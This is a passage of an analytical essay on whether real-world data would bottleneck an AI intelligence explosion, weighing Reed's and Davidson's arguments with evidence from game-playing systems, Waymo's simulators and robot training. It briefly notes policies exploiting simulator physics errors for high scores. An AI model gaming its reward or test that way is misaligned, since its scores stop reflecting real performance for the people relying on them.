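Reed's other reason for doubting simulation, which he calls more fundamental and more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people who reveal it through what they buy and sell. Reed adds that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. For AI, this means that some data doesn't exist yet because the events that would create it haven't happened. Until a new kind of restaurant opens, nobody knows how many people will eat there, not even its future customers. An AI in a data centre could be arbitrarily intelligent and still lack the data to work out the answer.

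Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks before each game studying strategy and planning his turns, but within about five minutes the other players' moves have made his plans useless. He expects a superintelligence to have a similar experience when it leaves a data centre after a year.

The argument is strong for tasks where other people decide what counts as success, but many tasks aren't like that. The table sorts examples from Reed's essay by what determines the result.

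| Task | What determines success | Do people's choices create the data? | A source other than deploying AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Dominion | The rules and the other players | Only in part | Games against itself |
| Curing Alzheimer's | How patients' bodies respond | No | Laboratory work and clinical trials |
| Designing a tiny drone | Physics, then the enemy's countermeasures | Only in part | Prototypes and test flights |
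| Running a restaurant | Customers, staff and suppliers | Yes | Records from existing restaurants |
| Managing a large company | Customers, staff and rivals | Yes | Company records |
| Becoming president | Voters | Yes | Polls and past elections |

For the cure and the drone, the missing information is mostly about nature. An AI company may need years of experiments to get it, as Kevin Kelly argued about ageing, but it doesn't need a market. Reed's example of choosing between drone designs for Ukraine is an intermediate case, because the enemy adapts and only people at the front know how it is adapting.

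Even where the outcome does depend on people's choices, Hayek's point applies to humans as well as AIs. Human restaurateurs don't know in advance what customers will want, but some succeed because they have watched many other restaurants and adjust quickly after opening. Likewise, Reed's opponents in Twilight Imperium can't foresee the game any better than he can, yet one of them wins. An AI wouldn't need perfect foresight to do better than people. So although Hayek's argument shows that an AI couldn't plan an economy from a data centre, it doesn't show that an AI would be worse than a human newcomer at entering a market.

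Reed writes that if his argument is right, policymakers' growing attention to how AI companies use their models internally may be misplaced. A reader objected that an AI could be dangerous long before it could win elections or run companies. The reader argued that it would only need to be much better than people at some strategically important combination of skills, such as hacking, persuasion and AI research, and that simulated practice might be enough to learn those.

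Herbie Bradley, whose social media posts Reed credits as an earlier version of his view, argues more specifically that deployment might matter because the work in an economy changes as AI takes over parts of it. For example, once an AI handles routine insurance claims, adjusters spend their time on the unusual ones, and recordings from the year before no longer describe the job. A company that only recorded people at work would always be training its models for an earlier version of the economy. This is less of a problem if the models can adapt quickly.

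### How isolated the data centre would be

More than a billion people already use AI, so the company that first automates AI research will have plenty of contact with the outside world, and a software-only explosion doesn't require it to stop collecting data. Reed took the assumption of isolation from the scenario he was attacking, in which progress happens almost entirely inside data centres. He also quotes Bradley's warning not to treat AI laboratories as "a black box separate from the world". Davidson doesn't treat them that way, since in Forethought's account AI companies would have access to some real tasks and could use them to check learning methods developed on artificial ones.

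However, an AI company may learn less from a billion users than one would expect, because a typical conversation contains a question and an answer but not what happened next, such as whether a tenant who asked for legal advice kept the flat. Businesses have better records of how things turned out, but Davidson notes that AI companies currently win them as customers by promising never to train on their data. Reed concludes that organisations with such data have far more power than they realise. He makes an exception for coding and for some legal, marketing and communications work, where an AI company can learn a lot by using its own AI.

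Today's models also can't learn on the job as an employee does. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written notes to the next. A model may pick up a user's preferences during a long session, but it loses most of that understanding when the session ends. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does.

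Patel expects that once models can learn on the job, copies of the same model will work throughout the economy and combine what they learn, so that one AI will in effect be learning every job at once. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could produce a superintelligence quite rapidly, even without further progress in algorithms. By December 2025 he had added that it probably wouldn't give one company a runaway lead, because the ability to learn on the job would arrive in stages and competitors would copy each one.

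Reed presents Patel as an ally, and both expect experience on the job to be the main source of broad ability. But Reed thinks AI lacks the necessary data, which even a perfect learner would need, whereas Patel thinks it lacks the ability to learn efficiently. Patel has called robotics an algorithms problem rather than a data problem, because a person can learn to operate a robot by remote control with very little training. If the same is true of most work, an AI that learned as people do would need only modest amounts of real-world data, and Reed's third step would matter much less.

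Patel's own reason for doubting a software-only explosion is that automated AI researchers that can't learn as a child does seem unlikely to invent an algorithm that can, when people have failed to invent one for most of a century. In June 2026 he left that question for a later essay. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with him about how much depends on this ability to learn. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argues that models stuck at roughly their 2025 level would still transform the economy, because people would build their work around what the models can do.

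Reed argues that even if AI researchers invented such an algorithm inside the data centre, they couldn't tell it from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. One reader replied that this is true only if many algorithms would do equally well on every artificial task anyone could build but differ on real ones, which the reader thought unlikely. Another reader, who agreed with much of the essay, thought its weakest point was how much real-world data such tests would need. If a couple of hundred robots wandering around the grounds of a data centre for a year could collect enough, AI companies could do the testing themselves.

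## Tom Davidson's reply: a learning algorithm that needs little data

Davidson accepts that a model might be a novice at most jobs right after a software-only explosion. But in Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, he replies that the explosion only has to produce a learning algorithm that can pick up a job from as little data as a person does, however messy the data is. An AI company could then collect the data it needed in months, whereas with today's algorithms it might need millions of trajectories for every job.

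Automated researchers would have to find this algorithm inside a data centre, working mostly on digital tasks. The algorithm would then have to be about as efficient at learning tasks that nobody had used to develop it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an early and far more extreme form of this view in the 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In the story, a simulated humanity figures out how the outside world works from a few images sent years apart. Yudkowsky adds that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. Physical laws may be simple enough to guess from very little evidence, but a claims adjuster could not work out by reasoning alone which garages pad their bills. Davidson's argument requires only an AI that learns as fast as a human trainee, and human trainees show that this speed is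 possible.

### Why an algorithm may transfer when a trained model does not

Davidson's first example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for board games, which combines a neural network with a search procedure. For each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible move and estimates who will win. The search uses these numbers to select which continuations to examine, and it usually finds a better move than the network would alone. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. A better network improves the search, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from.

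Nothing in this procedure is specific to chess. DeepMind could give it the rules of Go, start again with random weights and get an excellent Go player. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, didn't need the rules, because it learned to predict the consequences of its moves. The review *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and outperformed its competitors on 46 of 60 Atari games.

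AlphaZero shows that a learning algorithm can transfer between games, but it used data very inefficiently in every game it learned. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) put its training at 21 million games in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. They calculated that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many.

The Transformer is used more widely than AlphaZero. It takes a sequence of tokens, turns each into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list with information from the others. Training determines which tokens should influence which. Tokens can represent more than words. For images, developers cut each picture into small patches and treat every patch as a token, and for control tasks they add tokens that represent actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) use the same Transformer design in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*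 to compress video of the game Minecraft and to predict what the screen will show after each mouse movement or key press. Davidson notes that the Transformer also works for controlling robots.

The Transformer is only part of a learning algorithm, however, and developers had to choose new inputs, outputs and training goals for each use. It also succeeded first in fields with plenty of recorded examples, such as text and images. Like AlphaZero, it is evidence that one method can learn many things, but not that it can do so from little data.

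The human brain does both. Davidson writes that evolution "designed" human learning for hunting on the savanna, yet it also works for string theory. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, Patel argues that evolution can't have done most of the training before birth, because the human genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. It holds about three gigabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading AI model take up terabytes. What evolution passed on must therefore be closer to a learning algorithm. People also take in far more data through their senses than through words, but Patel doesn't think this explains their intelligence, because blind and deaf people take in much less sensory data and are just as intelligent.

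The brain's success at modern work is a little less impressive than it looks, because people invented writing, mathematics and office jobs, and kept the versions that other people could learn. The same jobs might be harder for a machine that learned in a different way, even if it learned just as efficiently on average.

Davidson expects AI to match or exceed human sample efficiency by the end of the explosion, through some combination of better training from scratch, learning within the context window, synthetic data and new paradigms.

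### Better training from scratch

An intelligence explosion would fit many years of research on training methods into about one year. But Davidson estimates that models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much data as people do. Davidson is unsure whether better training alone would close this gap, because it is unclear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become.

Reed considers the record weak. He cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who credit better data with most of the improvement in what models achieve with a given amount of compute. A September 2026 experiment on Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, supports this. It trained small models with different combinations of training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the oldest recipe to the newest cut the compute needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly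 easy tests by a factor of 3.7, and switching from the oldest text collection to the newest cut it by a factor of 12.

Those savings are in compute, but we can use them to roughly estimate savings in data. The compute for a training run is proportional to model size times the amount of text. If developers reduce both by the same factor, 3.7 times less compute means about 1.9 times less text. At that pace, better recipes would take about a century to close a 100,000-fold gap, and researchers working ten times faster would still need about ten years.

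This estimate may be too pessimistic because the experiment used small models, and some improvements only help large ones. Developers have also had more reason to save compute than to save text, because until recently they could usually find more text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite situation, in which text is fixed and compute is unlimited. It used 200 million tokens, roughly as much language as Patel thinks a person takes in before adulthood.

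A network trained repeatedly on the same text tends to memorise it. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by penalising large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual, which let them use bigger models and more repetition. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. With enough compute, the combination could match their baseline method trained on 5.17 times as much text. In a separate test on mathematical data, their methods were 17.5 times as data-efficient as ordinary continued training.

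That is a large gain from fairly simple changes in a single paper. Seven independent 5.17-fold gains would close a 100,000-fold gap, but nobody knows whether that many exist.

OpenAI's latest models might contain such gains in sample efficiency, but the public data can't show it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures on how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from those figures that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The error can fall because a company has used more text, more chips or a better algorithm. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated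 research and a large amount of compute almost at once. Outsiders can't determine how much of the fall came from sample efficiency unless OpenAI publishes how much text each model trained on.

### Learning within the context window

A language model can also learn without any change to its weights. It can often do a task it couldn't do before if its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, contains instructions or examples. Davidson writes that this kind of learning is already much more sample-efficient and flexible than training from scratch.

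In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared how language models and people learned simple grid games whose rules they had to discover. Thirty-two people had played the games in a brain scanner, seeing only unlabelled coloured shapes. Eight language models received the same information as text, with objects named by colour. At each step, a model could read its earlier moves, their results and its earlier reasoning.

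The best models needed about as many steps as people did to win a level for the first time. The most successful one, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65% of the levels, while people solved 75%. The models did worse when they had to win the same level again, taking a median of 45 to 88 steps, depending on the model, compared with 32 for people. Some of the smaller models repeated their first winning route even when their reasoning had already included a shorter one.

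This is good evidence that AI can already learn some new tasks about as fast as people. The models did have help, since their instructions described how such games generally work and they received exact text instead of a picture. *AtariBench* (2026) tested models that play Atari games from images. Agents trained with RL on each game outranked every model on 14 of 16 games. Those agents are specialists, not human beginners, so the result shows only that learning in context doesn't yet replace long practice at fast visual games.

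Jobs also take much longer to learn than grid games. A new employee builds up knowledge over months, and Davidson acknowledges that learning in context doesn't work over such long periods. He thinks the solution is probably "neuralese", where a model keeps notes in its own internal numbers instead of in words. These notes would stay in the context for the model to use later. The weights would act as a learning algorithm, and the notes would hold what the model had learned on the job.

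Davidson thinks this would probably work but might require a change in model design as big as the introduction of the Transformer. The approach is therefore less certain than suggested by the results on grid games, which came from models that kept their notes in words.

### Synthetic data and practice in a learned game

Davidson argues that synthetic data could reduce how much real-world experience an AI needs. If an AI can turn one hour of real experience into a thousand hours of useful practice, it needs only the one real hour. He gives EfficientZero, a 2021 system by Ye and colleagues, as an example.

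EfficientZero builds on MuZero. One part of the system converts the game's screen into a list of numbers that represents the current state. Another predicts how those numbers will change after a possible action and how many points the action will earn. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates the points still to come. Before each move, the system searches through imagined sequences of actions and chooses an action that leads to a good predicted result. It then trains all its parts on what actually happened and on the results of its searches.

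MuZero does poorly when it has little experience, because it learns its model of the game only from points and from its own estimates. Ye and colleagues made three changes:

- **More to learn from each screen.** EfficientZero predicts the next state, then compares the prediction with the state it computes from the actual next screen. A state consists of hundreds of numbers, so one step of play provides far more information than a change in the score does.
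- **Easier predictions.** In the tennis-like game Pong, it is hard to predict the exact moment when a player who stands still will miss the ball, but easy to predict that it will happen soon. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total points over several steps.
- **Fresh use of old experience.** Records from early in training show how a worse player performed. EfficientZero uses a shorter piece of an old record and runs a new search from where the piece ends.

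The first change mattered most. Without it, the average score fell from 194% of the human level to 88%.

The table shows results on 26 Atari games. A score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches a human player who has had two hours to get used to the game. DQN is an earlier DeepMind system that learns without a model of the game.

| System | Real play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
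| DQN | about 925 hours | 220% | 96% |
| MuZero | about 2 hours | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero | about 2 hours | 194% | 109% |
| EfficientZero V2 | about 2 hours | 243% | 129% |

EfficientZero came close to DQN's mean score and beat its median with 500 times less data. Its performance varied widely between games. It scored about fourteen times the human level at Breakout, and without that game its mean would drop to about 145%. It beat the human player at 14 of the 26 games, but in Private Eye it did hardly better than random play.

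*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to simulated robots, which have to choose from a continuous range of movements. It beat DreamerV3, a well-known general-purpose algorithm, on 50 of 66 tasks. In the three years between the two versions, the mean Atari score rose by a quarter and the median by slightly less.

Methods without a model of the game have also improved. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) combined five copies of a large network called BBF and averaged their estimates. With the same two hours of play, this raised the score from 84% to 96% of the human level. The paper averaged only the middle half of its results, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table. The improvement took about eight times as much compute. Widening a single network until it was about as large as all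 five together took fourteen times as much compute and lowered the score to 72%.

Feigenbaum and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, got more out of their data by using more compute. A company in a software-only explosion would have to take that compute away from other experiments, but only once for each job.

The biggest advance since EfficientZero is probably Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues' Minecraft system. It learned from recordings to predict what would happen after each action, then practised inside its own predictions, without playing the real game during training. It was the first agent trained this way to collect diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and it used 100 times less data than an earlier OpenAI system. Only a small part of the video needed a record of the player's actions. This is encouraging for Davidson, because video of people at work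 would be much easier to collect than a complete record of their decisions.

### How far these results carry beyond games

AlphaZero was given the rules of its games, which have a clear score and can be restarted at will. MuZero learned without being given the rules, and Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft without playing the real game during training. But Minecraft follows the same rules every time, and a program can learn them from recordings. By contrast, a customer who has just lost an argument with an insurer won't behave the same way in the next conversation.

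The grid game results are a more serious problem for Davidson. Botos and colleagues also trained EfficientZero V2 on these games, and it needed orders of magnitude more steps than people to win a level for the first time. Once it had learned a level, it could win again in a median of 40 steps, almost as efficiently as people. The algorithm could therefore learn a new kind of game, but not with the human-like sample efficiency it had shown before.

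The Atari scores may overstate how closely EfficientZero's learning matched a person's. They compare a machine and a person after two hours each, although the person may have understood the game within minutes. The grid games measured how long each player took to work out the rules, which is closer to what a new employee must do. Language models did well on that measure, but they had already learned how games and objects behave from a vast amount of text, while EfficientZero V2 started from scratch.

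This suggests that a sample-efficient learner may need broad knowledge as well as a good algorithm. An AI company's language models already contain a great deal of such knowledge, so the result doesn't rule out Davidson's plan. But an AI might learn quickly only in fields close to those covered in its training data, and slowly in the fields with the least data, where efficiency would matter most.

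### New paradigms

If all these methods stop improving, Davidson expects automated researchers to look for entirely new ones. AI companies could try many approaches in parallel during an explosion, and they would have strong incentives to do so. This is the hardest route to assess, because nobody can measure progress towards an unknown method. Reed told the news site Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at inventing new paradigms.

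One reader of Davidson's essay suggested that the argument might be circular, because a software-only explosion might need the algorithm it is supposed to produce. As a field advances, the reader argued, good research taste requires learning quickly from a few recent results, so the explosion might be difficult or impossible until AI is about as sample-efficient as people.

Davidson expects AI to have poor sample efficiency when the explosion starts and to match people only late in it. He thinks the AI's speed, numbers and knowledge would make up for this in the meantime, and that the weakness would slow AI research but not stop it. The reader's objection matters most if the missing algorithm requires a conceptual breakthrough. Automated researchers with mediocre research taste could still find many small improvements by testing them, but a new paradigm is harder to find by trial and error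 when each trial takes a lot of compute.

### Testing whether an algorithm transfers

Davidson proposes that AI companies look for transfer directly:

1. They develop a learning algorithm on some digital tasks.
2. They measure how well it learns other digital tasks and a few real-world ones.
3. They change the algorithm and repeat the process until it transfers well.

For example, researchers might develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a convoluted government IT system. Davidson argues that an algorithm that can quickly learn such different tasks would probably also cope with real-world work. AI workers could narrow the remaining gap between training and real work by building practice tasks that closely resemble real jobs, using information from the internet, paid experts and companies that use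 AI.

Reed's doubt that anyone could rank learning algorithms without real problems applies to this plan, and Reed adds that evolution had diverse problems to work on. Davidson draws the opposite lesson from evolution, arguing that it did not select for brains that could do algebra or read, whereas an AI company can deliberately aim for transfer to new tasks and measure how much it gets.

Davidson's phrase about hunting on the savanna understates the variety of problems that human ancestors faced during evolution. They spent hundreds of millions of years finding food, escaping predators and dealing with one another in very different surroundings. Humans can learn algebra even though none of those problems involved it, so a learning algorithm can transfer to fields that played no part in its development. But the problems were all real, so evolution doesn't show that artificial ones would work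 as well.

The experience with EfficientZero V2 supports the testing plan, though it weakens the case for easy transfer. Botos and colleagues found the algorithm's weakness by testing it on a different set of computer games, without any contact with the economy. Digital tests can therefore eliminate many bad algorithms. Reed's objection is stronger when the task is to choose among the good ones.

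Algorithms could also come to depend on a feature that all the digital tasks share, such as quick feedback or the chance to start again. Developers can guard against the dependencies they think of, for example by delaying scores or allowing only one attempt, but they would need real tasks to find the ones they had missed.

Goodhart's law applies here too, so researchers who repeat the process would keep needing new test tasks. AI workers could produce new digital tasks quickly, but they couldn't make real tasks finish sooner. If it took three months to find out whether an AI had learned a job, a company could test hundreds of jobs at the same time, but it could learn from its mistakes only four times a year.

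## Self-driving cars and robots: how far simulation replaces physical experience

Makers of self-driving cars have been waiting for real-world results for more than two decades, so driving is a useful test of how slow learning from such results has to be. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a general lesson from it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Better software let companies drive their cars in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which in turn improved the software. AlphaZero improved through a similar loop by playing against itself, but it took only a few hours. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limits how much larger each round of driving can be than the one before.

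Suppose a company starts with 1,000 miles of driving and needs rounds of 100 million miles to encounter the rarest dangers. If each successful round makes it safe to drive ten times as far in the next, the company gets there in five steps. If each round only makes it safe to drive twice as far, it needs 17 steps, which would take 17 years at one year per step. Faster computers would not reduce the number of steps in either case. The company could take bigger steps only if it had other evidence that the next version of its software was safe.

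Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* emphasizes data instead, arguing that self-driving took so long largely because companies needed field trials to gather training data for the next generation of software. Simulation can help if safety is the main limit, by exposing faults before a car goes on the road, but if data is the main limit, simulation has the harder task of supplying that data.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in many other fields. Even mistakes in booking travel are too expensive for an AI to learn the job freely by trial and error. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so the loop may have to run separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". It is therefore mostly a prediction about Davidson's third phase, when AI spreads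 through the economy.

The history of self-driving cars probably overstates the delay that a much better learner would face. For roughly the first half of those two decades, neural networks were poor at recognising what a camera saw, so companies needed better algorithms as well as more driving data. An intelligence explosion would produce those algorithms sooner. Driving is also unusually dangerous to practise, because a mistake can kill a passer-by, whereas a robot's mistakes in a fenced-off room usually cause only minor damage.

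### Waymo's real and simulated miles

Waymo (2026), Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It reported in February that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles with no human driver, and that its software had driven billions of miles in simulation. That is about ten simulated miles for every real one if "billions" means only two billion, and about fifty if it means ten billion.

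Miles driven are a poor measure of learning because most real miles are uneventful, while engineers can fill simulated ones with hazards. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) explains that rare and dangerous events are under-represented in data from real cars. A company that relied on recordings alone would have very little data on events such as a car coming the wrong way down a motorway.

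Waymo's newest simulator, the Waymo World Model, addresses this gap. A world model is a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict what happens next, so it can generate scenes that nobody recorded. Waymo started from Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Genie 3 produces only video, but Waymo's cars also use lidar, which measures distances with pulses of laser light. According to Martechvibe, further training enabled the model to use what it had learned from two-dimensional video to generate three-dimensional lidar readings that match Waymo's own sensors. Engineers can now describe a scene and get simulated camera and lidar data for it.

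One of Waymo's demonstrations begins as a replay of a real event, then becomes a generated scene in which the car has to avoid a vehicle going the wrong way. Another example is snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* quotes the company as saying it can now explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet".

Sceptics told Transformer that AI models don't understand messy real-world settings well enough to generate realistic data about them, and won't until they have been trained on such data. Waymo partly got around this problem by using videos that other people had already recorded, which had nothing to do with running taxis. Its simulator still depends on an enormous amount of real-world data, but most of the variety came from those videos. Reed's claim that the data for most tasks doesn't exist before deployment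 is therefore too strong for driving. Some of it did exist, but nobody could use it until there were good world models.

This kind of simulator still has limits. Video shows what snow looks like but reveals little about how well a particular tyre grips it. Few people outside the companies that run driverless cars have much footage of how pedestrians behave around the cars, and pedestrians may take more risks once they learn that the cars always stop. Engineers can request only events they have thought of. A company could also generate a million wrong-way drivers without learning whether its cars will meet one every month or every ten years.

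Companies also need real miles to prove that their cars are safe. The US has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. A fleet exactly that dangerous would have about a one in seven chance of covering 200 million miles without a death, so even a perfect record over that distance would be only moderate evidence that the fleet was safer than people. The chance falls to one in twenty at about 300 million miles. Less serious crashes are much more common, so they can provide evidence sooner. Simulated miles can't settle the question, because the company also needs to find out whether its simulator is right. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) quotes Waymo calling simulation one of three pillars of its approach to safety, so the company doesn't rely on it alone.

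Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. A driving simulator could contain a similar flaw, for example if simulated pedestrians always glanced at the car before stepping into the road.

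### What a learner driver already knows

People who expect a fast intelligence explosion often point out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Transformer uses this example to illustrate how much less data people need than Waymo did. At 30 miles an hour, 20 hours is 600 miles, and Waymo's 200 million miles are more than 300,000 times as many.

That ratio exaggerates the gap. Waymo's software could already drive without a person when it covered those miles, many of them with passengers, so they don't measure how much driving it needed to learn. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is also not a very good driver. New drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, and a robotaxi company has to do better than experienced drivers.

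The teenager also has a large head start. By the age of 16, a person has spent about 80,000 waking hours learning how objects move, judging distances and guessing what other people are about to do. Most teenagers have crossed thousands of roads, ridden a bicycle and watched their parents drive. They can read signs and understand spoken advice. Before their first driving lesson, they know that a child may run after a ball that rolls into the street. The lessons only have to teach the controls, the traffic rules and the habit of looking in the right places.

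The 20 hours show how little extra practice a learner needs when, like the language models in the grid games, it starts with broad knowledge. Waymo's use of Genie 3 is similar, with general knowledge first and a smaller amount of specialised training afterwards. This pattern leaves open whether a model can get the general knowledge just by watching. Children also learn by pushing, dropping and squeezing things to find out what each action does. Most work with robots involves handling objects, so it tests whether watching is enough better than driving does, where a good driver touches only the controls.

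### Training a robot in a physics simulator

In robotics, a policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into movements. Engineers often train one in a physics simulator, which differs from a world model in that people write its rules, using the equations of motion. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Engineers describe the robot to the simulator, including the shape and weight of each part, the range of each joint and the strength of each motor. They add a floor and any objects the task requires.
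2. The policy receives simulated sensor readings and chooses motor commands. The simulator calculates the forces, moves everything forward by a few thousandths of a second, and sends back new readings.
3. When the attempt ends, a program scores it, for example by how long the robot stayed upright. RL then adjusts the policy.
4. After many attempts, engineers copy the policy onto the real robot.
5. They compare how the robot moves with what the simulator predicted, correct the simulator and train again.

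Practice in the simulator costs very little. If a company runs 4,000 simulated robots at once at normal speed, the policy gets about five and a half months of experience in an hour, and no robot is damaged when it falls. Problems usually start at step four.

Friction is a common reason that policies trained in simulation fail on real robots. Suppose a robot lifts a block that weighs 5 newtons, about half a kilogram, by pressing on it from both sides with two fingers. Each finger can hold up a weight equal to its pressing force times the coefficient of friction, which is lower for slippery surfaces. If engineers set the coefficient to 0.5 in the simulator, each finger has to press with at least 5 newtons. A policy rewarded for pressing gently might learn to press with 6. If the real block is slipperier, with a coefficient of 0.3, each finger needs more than 8 newtons, and the robot drops the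 block every time.

Contact causes errors that are harder to correct. To save computation, many simulators treat hard objects as perfectly rigid, or let them overlap slightly and then push them apart. This makes little difference when a robot walks across a room, but when it puts a key into a lock, a fraction of a millimetre determines whether the key goes in or jams. Cloth is even harder to simulate because it can fold in so many ways. RL can also exploit mistakes in the simulated physics, for example by learning to stamp on the floor in a way that throws the robot forward. The policy then gets a high score for a movement that is impossible in reality, which is a simple case of the Goodhart problem that worries Reed.

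Real sensors also differ from simulated ones. Camera images can have glare and blur, and they arrive late. If a robot's hand is moving at one metre a second and the latest image is a twentieth of a second old, the hand is five centimetres away from where it appears to be.

Engineers deal with many of these problems by randomising the simulator. Instead of setting the coefficient of friction to 0.5, they might choose a new value between 0.25 and 0.8 for every attempt, and do the same with the block's weight, the lighting and the camera delay. A policy that has to succeed at every value will learn to press with at least 10 newtons, which is enough for the real block. But it also becomes too cautious, and a grip of 10 newtons might crush a paper cup that 5 newtons would not.

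A policy with some memory can do better. It can start gently and press harder if it senses the block slipping. It has learned entirely in simulation how to measure the friction of a real object in a fraction of a second. This is a small version of what Davidson hopes for, since the policy learned how to learn in simulation and needed only the last piece of information from the real world. But it works only if the real friction falls within the range the engineers chose, and they need measurements of real objects to choose a sensible range. Randomisation also can't make up for something missing from the simulator altogether, such as a sticky patch on the block.

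Training in simulation has worked best for controlling a robot's own body, because engineers know the body's measurements precisely and the floor is usually flat and hard. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a controller for humanoid robots that Nvidia, the chipmaker, and its collaborators trained in simulation. It then worked on a real robot without further training. HOVER turns instructions, such as a position for the head and hands or a speed for the whole body, into rapid motor signals. It can work with any humanoid that Nvidia's simulator can represent.

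### Human demonstrations and learned world models

Household chores require robots to handle objects as well as balance, and many companies rely on demonstrations to teach this. A person operates the robot by remote control while it records what its cameras see and how its joints move, and the company trains a policy to imitate the recordings. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who designed a set of challenges says that an operator does each task hundreds of times. He had expected some of his tasks, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, to require robots that can sense force. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he found that its robots managed with cameras alone and that the company had added more demonstrations.

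Recording 500 two-minute demonstrations takes about 17 hours, close to the teenager's 20 hours of driving. But the teenager can then drive on nearly any road, while the robot has learned only one task, spreading peanut butter. Whether data becomes a bottleneck therefore depends on how many tasks need a fresh set of demonstrations. At 17 hours per task, 100 operators working full-time could record demonstrations for a thousand tasks in about a month, but a million tasks would take them most of a century.

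Transfer between robots reduces the amount of data a company has to record, because it doesn't have to start again whenever it buys a new machine. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the humanoid Apollo and a third robot could perform tasks it had demonstrated only on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot. Transfer also worked in the other direction.

Robots can also practice inside world models like Waymo's. These models can in principle learn from video how cloth folds or water spills, without anyone writing equations for it. Dreamer 4's success at Minecraft showed that an agent can learn a long task inside such a model. The table compares the main sources of practice for robots.

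| Source of practice | What has to come from the real world | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Measurements of the robot and the objects it handles | Soft objects and tightly fitting parts |
| Demonstrations by remote control | Every example | Situations that no operator demonstrated |
| Learned world model | Large amounts of video, and recordings from the robot's own sensors | Events unlike any in the recordings, and forces that video doesn't show |

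Developers combine real and simulated data. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Google uses its general model Gemini 4 Argon to create simulated training data from real situations and to analyse why robots failed at a task. Developers can then use one real failure to generate a lot of simulated practice. The robot still has to fail in the real world first, but it may need to do so less often.

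### Robots in a car factory

Google DeepMind used its latest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in the factory trial that produced the 96% success rate. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, described it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns pictures and instructions into movements. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported that success rates rose by 30–100% over earlier models, depending on the kind of task, and that the robots worked 20–30% faster. The tasks included tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report.

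The factory trial took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, took loose metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers. A second Google model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line, as 凤凰网科技 points out. This makes the 96% hard to interpret. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could be as low as 80%, but if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the true rate is almost certainly above 94%. It also matters what counted as a success. If the figure applies to single brackets and a container needs ten of them, the robot would fill about two thirds of the containers without a mistake.

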